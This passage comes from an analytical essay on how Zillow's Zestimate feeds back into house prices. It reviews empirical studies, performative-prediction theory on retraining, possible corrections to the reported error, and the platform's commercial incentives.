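| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in Zestimates before listing | Gap in list prices | Gap in sale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
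| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the disturbances spread to later homes and then faded, since none of the gaps was statistically significant from September onwards. The evidence of fading is strongest for sale prices. By the end of the year, the 95 percent interval for the sale-price gap ran from about −8 to 3 percent, which excludes a gap as large as the one in May and June. For list prices, the interval ran from about −3 to 8 percent, so a gap of 4 or 5 percent could have lasted all year undetected.

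The 5.6 percent gap in the first row is also odd. A home that found a buyer in mid-March would typically not have closed until late April, so its sale price could hardly have raised the Zestimates of homes listed in March. The gap is only weakly significant and probably reflects some other difference between the zip codes. The later gaps might have disappeared without the algorithm, if local demand was unusually strong for a few months and then weakened.

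In the 2022 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues found that buyers and sellers relied more on a Zestimate that was close to or above what local comparables suggested than on one that was below. Both the simulation and the argument about shrinking errors assume that people follow high and low estimates equally. Suppose half the estimates are 5 percent too high and people give them a weight of 0.2, while the other half are 5 percent too low and get a weight of 0.1. The errors average zero, but prices rise by 0.25 percent on average. If sale prices pass fully into the next estimates, prices settle about 0.3 percent too high. This effect is small, but it doesn't fade as the effect of a single shock would, because new errors continue to raise prices on average.

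### What buyers and sellers gained

In the third study, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (*Marketing Science*, 2025), Fu, Huang and colleagues examined whether the Zestimate made people better off. They used data on 4,027 Pittsburgh homes listed between February and October 2019 to estimate a structural model, which uses observed behaviour to infer what buyers and sellers want and what they know, and then calculates how they would act in other circumstances. They found that the Zestimate benefits both buyers and sellers.

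INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) that buyer surplus was on average 5.94 percent higher, and seller profit 4.36 percent higher, than in a market without the Zestimate. These are percentages of buyers' and sellers' gains from trade, not of house prices.

| | Buyer surplus | Seller profit |
|---|---|---|
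| All neighbourhoods | +5.94% | +4.36% |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | +9.09% | +4.78% |
| Richer neighbourhoods | +7.26% | +4.21% |

The average for buyers is lower than the figure for either group because it also includes a middle group. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* reports slightly different average gains, 5.4 percent for buyers and 4.2 percent for sellers. It finds that buyers gained 8.3 percent in poor neighbourhoods, 3.2 percent in middle-income ones and 6 percent in rich ones.

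Zestimates were less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, yet people there gained the most because they had been less certain about home values. INFORMS quotes one of the researchers as saying that total surplus could rise by "another 31%" if Zestimates were as accurate in poorer neighbourhoods as in richer ones. Since the Zestimate adds only about 5 percent to total surplus, he presumably means that this gain would be 31 percent larger.

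Most of the benefit comes from sellers being more patient. Suppose an owner worries that her home is worth only $380,000 and is inclined to accept the first offer, of $385,000. After seeing an estimate of $400,000, she waits for someone who will pay $402,000. The sale takes longer, but the home goes to a buyer who probably values it more. In Malik and Manzoor's model, by contrast, sellers benefit because they agree on prices sooner and wait less. The Pittsburgh result is direct evidence that displayed estimates need not worsen the matching of buyers to homes, at least at the 2019 level of reliance on them.

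Individual errors still hurt some people. Buyers gained in 73 percent of cases where the Zestimate was too high, but sellers gained in only 44 percent of cases where it was too low. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* adds that high estimates can lengthen the time to sale and low ones can reduce the price, but that the benefit of lower uncertainty outweighs these harms overall.

The result does not settle whether feedback reduces a market's surplus. The paper's abstract describes no retraining on sales that the Zestimate has influenced, and according to Miller, the Zestimate in the model is an unbiased signal of a home's value. That assumption is hard to reconcile with errors shared by a whole neighbourhood, which in theory do the most lasting damage. Miller also reports that the model has no bidding wars and that its buyers look at one home at a time. The paper thus compares a market with the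 2019 Zestimate to a market with none. In Malik and Manzoor's formulas, sellers also gain at a reliance of about 0.15 in the earlier example, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

*Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, a doctoral dissertation from Georgia State University, reports less favourable results. Sellers whose Zestimates were too high asked inflated prices. On average, they later cut those prices by 2 percent and took 3 days longer to sell. They still got more than sellers of similar homes with low Zestimates, but they were also more likely to withdraw their homes from the market. Such withdrawals can waste surplus without affecting the platform's error rate.

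The evidence on delay looks contradictory because a high estimate can have two opposing effects. It makes a given asking price look like a bargain, which speeds up the sale, but it also encourages the seller to ask for more, which slows it down. The net effect depends on how much list prices respond to the estimate, and the two main studies disagree on that number. In Malik and Manzoor's data, homes with high estimates sold about 4 days sooner, although the difference is only weakly significant. The 2022 version of Fu and colleagues' study also found faster sales among homes with the same list price, especially where the Zestimate was just above the asking price.

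Several studies, including Troncoso et al. (2023), find that sellers who list below the Zestimate tend to earn less, though Silaghi et al. report that they may sell faster. The lower list price may not be the cause of the lower sale price, because some of these sellers may have known about a problem, such as a leaking roof, that the Zestimate did not reflect.

### Whether reliance is growing

Malik and Manzoor's main prediction is that people rely more on the platform's estimates as it reports smaller errors. None of these tests measures reliance over several years. Malik and Manzoor's own estimate covers about one year, and Fu and colleagues estimated the response to the Zestimate only for 2019. The COVID-19 test covered a longer period, but it tracked the size of a disturbance, and disturbances can die out even while people are coming to rely more on the estimates.

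Some evidence supports one part of the mechanism. In the 2022 version, Fu and colleagues found that people responded less to a home's Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable homes nearby had been far from their actual prices. They regard this as a limit on the feedback. But the same habit would make people trust Zestimates more when errors look small, as they do in a market where people rely heavily on Zestimates.

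They also found that sellers followed the Zestimate more closely in neighbourhoods with varied homes and in Austin, where sale prices are not public. The Zestimate also followed list prices more closely there, so the feedback was stronger in both directions. Reliance seems highest for cheap homes, and buyers and sellers in poor neighbourhoods gain the most from the Zestimate, so they may also be the most exposed if reliance grows.

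Malik and Manzoor see a hint of overconfidence in Zillow's June 2021 update. The range displayed around a Zestimate averaged 22.69 percent wide in the three months before the update and 24.66 percent in the three months after, even though the estimates had become more accurate.

| | Three months before the update | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the displayed range | 22.69% | 24.66% |
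| Average error against sale prices | 4.36% | 3.41% |
| Error that 95 percent of homes stayed within | 23.41% | 16.37% |

They suggest that the old ranges were too narrow and that Zillow corrected them. That is plausible, since a range 22.69 percent wide extends only about 11 percent either side of the estimate, while the estimates for one home in twenty were off by more than 23 percent. But their theory describes a different kind of overconfidence, in which the platform's reported error is correct for sale prices and too small only for true values. Ranges too narrow even for sale prices would suggest that Zillow had simply miscalculated them. Zillow may also never have meant the range to cover 95 percent of sales.

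Zillow's published accuracy offers a rough check on whether reliance has risen. Zillow reported a median error of 6.9 percent for off-market homes in March 2022, according to Fu and colleagues. The figures quoted earlier for 2025 and 2026 are 7.01 and 7.20 percent. If reliance had risen from 0.15 to 0.5 while the estimates' true accuracy stayed the same, the reported error would have fallen to about 4 percent. A less predictable market could have hidden part of that fall, but errors should move towards zero as a market approaches full reliance, and the reported error has not fallen in four years.

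Comparisons between homes in the same city also miss any effect that algorithms have on the whole market. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, uses a design better suited to measuring such effects. The move from paper to digital housing records in the US made it cheaper to value houses by algorithm, and Raymond uses this change to study who enters the market, who ends up with which homes, and at what prices. The paper covers algorithmic valuation in general rather than the Zestimate, but the same approach, comparing whole markets over several years, could track how reliance changes.

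## What retraining and other corrections can do

Companies already retrain their models on new sales, but this removes old errors only if part of the new data would be the same whatever the model had displayed. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic work out how large that part has to be and how closely retraining can then follow a changing market.

### Retraining when part of the data drifts on its own

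They describe the data at date t, after a company deploys a model with parameters θ, as

D_t(θ) = (1 − w) × D(θ) + w × P_t

D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model. P_t is the outside part, which drifts for its own reasons, and w is its weight, from 0 to 1. At each date there is a stable model, the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces, and this model moves as P_t moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that each retraining multiplies the company's distance from the current stable model by at most

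γ = (1 − w) × εβ/μ

Here ε is how far the data moves in response when the parameters change by one unit. β is how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. μ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less new data shifts the best parameters.

Suppose the model predicts a single price and its loss is half the squared error, so β and μ are both 1. Buyers in the responding part of the data overreact and pay $1.50 more for every extra dollar on the estimate, so ε is 1.5. If all the data responds to the model (w = 0), γ is 1.5, and an estimate that starts $10,000 from the stable one is $15,000 away after one retraining and $22,500 away after two. With w = 0.5, γ is 0.75, and the distance falls to $7,500 after one retraining, about $5,600 after two, and less than $1,000 after nine. In other cases, retraining can still converge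 when γ is above 1, but it is not guaranteed to.

The one-group housing model fits this scheme. If a share α of homes sold at the displayed estimate and the rest at their true value, the average price would follow Malik and Manzoor's pricing rule. Then w is 1 − α, ε is 1, and γ equals the reliance α, since each round in that model multiplied a shared error by α. The true value is the only stable estimate unless w is 0, in which case every estimate is stable.

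A stable model that keeps moving is never quite within reach, so Lee and Zrnic measure regret, the company's total excess loss compared with using the stable model at every date. For repeated retraining with γ below 1,

regret ≤ L/(1 − γ) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable model)

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters. With γ = 0.75 and a starting distance of 10, regret never exceeds 40L if the stable model stays put, however long the company carries on. If the stable model moves by 1 each round, every round can add another 4L, and the average excess loss need not shrink. The same factor, 1/(1 − γ), determines how far estimates fall behind steadily rising values in the one-group housing model.

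Lee and Zrnic tested this on data about 30,000 credit card holders, whose behaviour they simulated. People in the responding part changed some of their features to get a better credit score, and people in the outside part did not. When the outside part shifted at random each round, regret was lower the faster its weight faded. When it stayed fixed, regret was higher the faster its weight faded, and retraining did best with no feedback.

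To approach the optimal model instead of the stable one, a company has to learn how the data responds. One of the paper's methods shows slightly different models to two halves of the population, compares their losses, and takes a step towards the better one. Its regret grows at most in proportion to

d × √T × (1 + total movement of the optimal model)

where d is the number of parameters and T the number of rounds. This bound requires that the performative risk have a single valley, so that steps downhill lead to the lowest point. Under a further technical condition, that holds if μ is at least 2(1 − w)εβ. In the example with overreacting buyers, this means a w of at least two thirds, whereas ordinary retraining converges once w passes one third. Outside drift makes the target harder to follow, and feedback makes it harder to optimise.

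These guarantees apply only loosely to a real pricing model. A neural network's loss does not have the regular curvature that the proofs assume, and a bound proportional to the number of parameters is of little use for a model with millions of them. The theory also takes w as given, but in Malik and Manzoor's market w falls as people come to trust the estimates. If reliance reaches 1, γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

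### A stable model in a market that loses surplus

Regret measures prediction errors, so a company can have zero regret while the market does badly. Suppose half the homes in a group have a view that the website's data leaves out. Those homes are worth $420,000 and the others $380,000. Owners with a view will sell only if they expect at least $412,000, and some buyers value such homes at $425,000. Without the website's estimates, every home sells.

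The website now shows $400,000 for every home, the average of past sales, and reliance is 0.5. A home with a view would sell for $410,000, so its owner keeps it. The other homes sell for $390,000, which becomes the next estimate, and further retraining brings the estimate down to $380,000. At that point it matches every sale price, so the prediction loss is zero and the model is both stable and optimal. But no home with a view sells, and the market loses $13,000 on each one, before search costs.

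An estimate of $406,000 would bring the homes with a view back to the market. They would sell for $413,000 and homes without a view for $393,000, so the estimate would be $7,000 too low for the first group and $13,000 too high for the second. This model would be less accurate but produce more surplus, though people who buy homes without a view would pay $13,000 too much. Recording which homes have a view would be better than using either model.

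### Reporting a corrected error

Malik and Manzoor model what happens when the platform corrects nothing. They discuss corrections only in words, and their first suggestion is to measure reliance, for example by hiding some estimates at random, and use it to adjust the reported error. Rearranging their formula for measured error gives

true error = measured error/(1 − α)² − δ × private valuation error

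If reliance is 0.5 and the measured error equals the private valuation error, the true error is 4 − 1/6 times the measured one, or about 3.8 times. These errors are variances, so a reported typical error of $10,000 means a true typical error of about $19,600. The next table keeps the reported error and the private valuation error at $10,000 each and shows what happens if the company gets reliance slightly wrong.

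| Reliance α | Corrected typical error | With α 0.05 too low | With α 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $11,000 | $10,300 | $11,800 |
| 0.5 | $19,600 | $17,700 | $21,800 |
| 0.9 | $99,900 | $66,500 | $200,000 |

At a reliance of 0.15, the correction is small. An experiment with 10,700 sales per group would narrow reliance to between about 0.05 and 0.25, and the corrected error to between $9,700 and $12,700. When reliance is high, the correction matters a great deal but is hard to get right. At full reliance, correction is impossible, so a platform has to start measuring reliance well before it reaches that point.

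Publishing the corrected error would put everyone in the position of Malik and Manzoor's informed sellers, whose reliance on the estimates does not rise to 1. It would not improve the estimates, and one correction would not suit every home. Malik and Manzoor's rough fit suggests that reliance is about 0.5 for the cheapest homes. If so, a reported error of 7.2 percent corresponds to a corrected error of about 14 percent for those homes, compared with 8.5 percent at average reliance.

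A seller who wants to predict what her home will sell for while everyone can see the estimate still needs the uncorrected figure, which is the estimate's error against sale prices. She needs the corrected figure to decide how far to trust the estimate over her own judgement.

Platforms could also explain the current error figure better, because people can mistake a median error for a maximum. Johansen (2025), in *Zillow Zestimate Accuracy*, takes a median error of 7.06 percent to mean that the estimate for a $1 million home could be off by "as much as $70,000". The estimates for half of all homes are off by more than the median. A reader who makes this mistake will trust the estimate too much even in a market without feedback.

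### Training only on sales without an estimate

Malik and Manzoor's second suggestion, which they call more conservative, is for the platform to hide its estimates for some homes and train only on the sales of those homes. The platform then does not need to know how much people rely on the estimates it does show.

Learning only from sales where the estimate was hidden removes the feedback but shrinks the sample. Suppose a group has 25 sales a round and the platform hides its estimates for a fifth of them. It then has 5 sales to learn from, and the noise variance in their average price is five times what it would be with 25 unexposed sales. The table below gives the estimate's error variance in the one-group model, with the variance of drift set to 1. In the low-noise columns, the noise variance with 25 unexposed sales is 1/150 of the drift variance, which is the ratio for $1 million homes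 if people typically misjudge them by $10,000, δ is 1/6, and values typically drift by 1 percent a round. In the high-noise columns, the two variances are equal.

| Reliance α | Low noise, all sales | Low noise, hidden fifth only | High noise, all sales | High noise, hidden fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.76 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.03 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

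At a reliance of 0.15, hiding estimates doesn't help, whether or not sale prices are fairly regular. At 0.5, hiding them removes a quarter of the error variance if prices are fairly regular, but more than triples it if they are not. A platform could reduce the noise by pooling sales over larger areas, but it would then ignore more of the differences between homes.

People would also lose the use of the hidden estimates. If the gains INFORMS reports for Pittsburgh were proportional to the number of homes with an estimate, hiding a fifth of the estimates would cut buyers' gain by about 1.2 percentage points and sellers' by about 0.9. The loss would be largest in poorer neighbourhoods, where people gained the most.

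Hiding a home's estimate would also not free its sale from influence, since people can still look up the neighbours' estimates. Malik and Manzoor add that people may not think the estimate is missing by chance. A buyer might suspect that something is wrong with the home. Other sources of estimates are multiplying too. Whiddon (2026), in *AI is Changing Home Value Estimates Beyond Zestimate*, writes that consumers now use AI for home values and pricing advice. If a chatbot draws on published estimates, or on sales they influenced, those estimates can still affect the price of a home whose page shows none.

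### Optimising welfare in place of accuracy

Neither correction changes what the platform's model aims for. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, propose replacing the average accuracy of a model with a weighted average of people's gains:

welfare = average of g(x) × u(x, y; π)

Here u is what person x gains under the policy π when the outcome is y, and g is the weight that society gives that person. Maximising accuracy is the special case in which everyone counts equally and gains one unit from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. A company that maximises accuracy has therefore made a choice about whose gains matter.

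The alternative has three versions, each building on the one before. The simplest weights each prediction by how much the person benefits if it is right. For home values, that could mean giving more weight to families with all their savings in one house. The second adds decisions made under a limit, such as a fixed number of loans. The third adds people's own choices, including whether to take part at all. The example of homes with a view requires the third version, because the surplus depends on which owners list their homes.

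Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge several difficulties. If a platform asks people how much they would benefit from an accurate estimate, everyone has a reason to give the highest answer. Somebody has to choose the weights, and even equal weights are a value judgement. A commercial platform may want something other than welfare, so a regulator would have to give it a reason to change. Testing is also hard, because welfare depends on what people would have done under a different policy, and most studies so far combine real data with simulated behaviour.

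Rosenfeld and Xu concentrate on cases where knowing the outcome would be enough to make the right decision, and leave most cases where the decision changes the outcome for later work. Housing is in the second group because a displayed estimate changes the sale price. A housing platform would therefore need the experiments described earlier before it could calculate the welfare effects of a new display rule.

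Rosenfeld and Xu's proposal could also lead a platform to mislead buyers. In the example with the views, a platform that maximised surplus might knowingly show $406,000 for homes worth $380,000, and buyers who found out would have good reason to stop trusting it. Rosenfeld and Xu consider the objection that companies could keep training for accuracy and leave the rest to policy. They doubt that this is enough in general, but for price estimates it would at least keep the number on the page the platform's honest best guess.

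### The platform's incentives

Malik and Manzoor suggest plausible incentives for the platform but do not model it as an agent with its own aims. The first incentive they name is advertising revenue. A small reported error makes estimates look informative, which probably attracts visitors, and visitors bring in revenue from estate agents.

Zillow does make money from agents. Zillow Group (2021) reported that Premier Agent, which sells advertising to them, brought in $359 million in the third quarter of 2021. That was three quarters of the revenue of a division that made $130 million before tax. HousingWire's *Zillow launches Zillow Pro membership to turn consumer insights into agent leads* (2026) describes a newer service that gives agents real-time information about what their clients do, so consumer activity is still part of what Zillow sells. These figures do not show that a higher reported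 error would drive visitors away.

Competition could put the first platform to correct its figures at a disadvantage. Rosenfeld and Xu cite Zillow and Redfin as platforms that compete to provide better prices. Suppose Zillow replaced its reported error of 7.2 percent with a corrected 8.5, while a rival kept reporting an uncorrected 7.5. The rival would look more accurate, although at the same level of reliance its corrected figure would be 8.8. A rule that made every platform apply the same correction would remove this disadvantage. Malik and Manzoor call for policymakers to monitor and regulate algorithmic pricing but do not propose a specific rule.

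The second incentive they describe comes from buying homes to resell, since a company that does this is the kind of seller that benefits from full reliance. Its random errors average out over many sales. Other errors do not, but they lose the company less money when resale buyers rely more on its estimates. Suppose it offers $400,000 for homes that look alike in its data, half of them worth $420,000 and half $380,000. Only the owners of the worse homes accept. If resale buyers ignore the company's estimate, it loses $20,000 on each home, before costs. If they give a displayed estimate of $400,000 a weight of 0.15, it loses $17,000, and at a weight of 0.9 it loses only $2,000.

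Zillow's own programme, Zillow Offers, ended while it was still buying homes. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

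Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, reports on four economists who studied such companies with data from 2013 to 2018. They found that the business was profitable only for homes that were easy to value and sell. Algorithms miss things like street noise, and owners of flawed homes are the most eager to accept an average price. One of the four, Amit Seru, thinks Zillow went wrong partly by starting to buy less standard homes. None of these accounts names feedback as a cause of the losses. The closure removed, at least for Zillow, the incentive that Malik and Manzoor describe, but it also ended the part of the business in which Zillow itself bore the loss when it misvalued a home.

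Malik and Manzoor leave reputation, the threat of regulation and ethics as open questions. Rivals now compete on trust. *Can Kelley Blue Book Homes weaken Zillow’s grip on home values* (Davis, 2026) describes a new service that presents its pricing as more trustworthy than the Zestimate. The service also sends sellers to screened agents, so it too has a reason to attract as many sellers as it can. Reputation works as a check only if customers can tell when an estimate is wrong, which is harder when reliance is high.

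The public information about Zillow's recent changes concerns accuracy and responsiveness. Zillow says its latest model uses more historical data and better reflects recent sales, "listing signals" and local trends. Faster updating helps estimates keep up with changing tastes, but listing signals bring in prices that owners chose after looking at earlier estimates. Zillow once said it kept list prices out of the Zestimate to keep the estimate independent.

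By 2018 that had changed, as Inman's *What's The Deal With Zillow Changing Its Zestimates?* (2018) reported. A home in Carmichael, California, was listed at $380,000 and had a Zestimate of $380,414. When the home went under contract for $335,000, its Zestimate immediately fell to $346,364. A local appraiser concluded that the algorithm weighted the list price heavily, and Zillow told Inman that he was at least partly right.

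List prices and estimates form a shorter feedback loop that runs before any home sells. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, a list price 1 point higher raises the home's estimate by 0.565 points. If owners pass 73% of an error in the estimate into the list price, about 41% of the error returns to the estimate through the list price alone. If they pass on 10%, as Malik and Manzoor found, about 6% returns. To avoid this loop, a platform that trained only on sales with hidden estimates would also have to leave out list prices set by owners who had seen an estimate.
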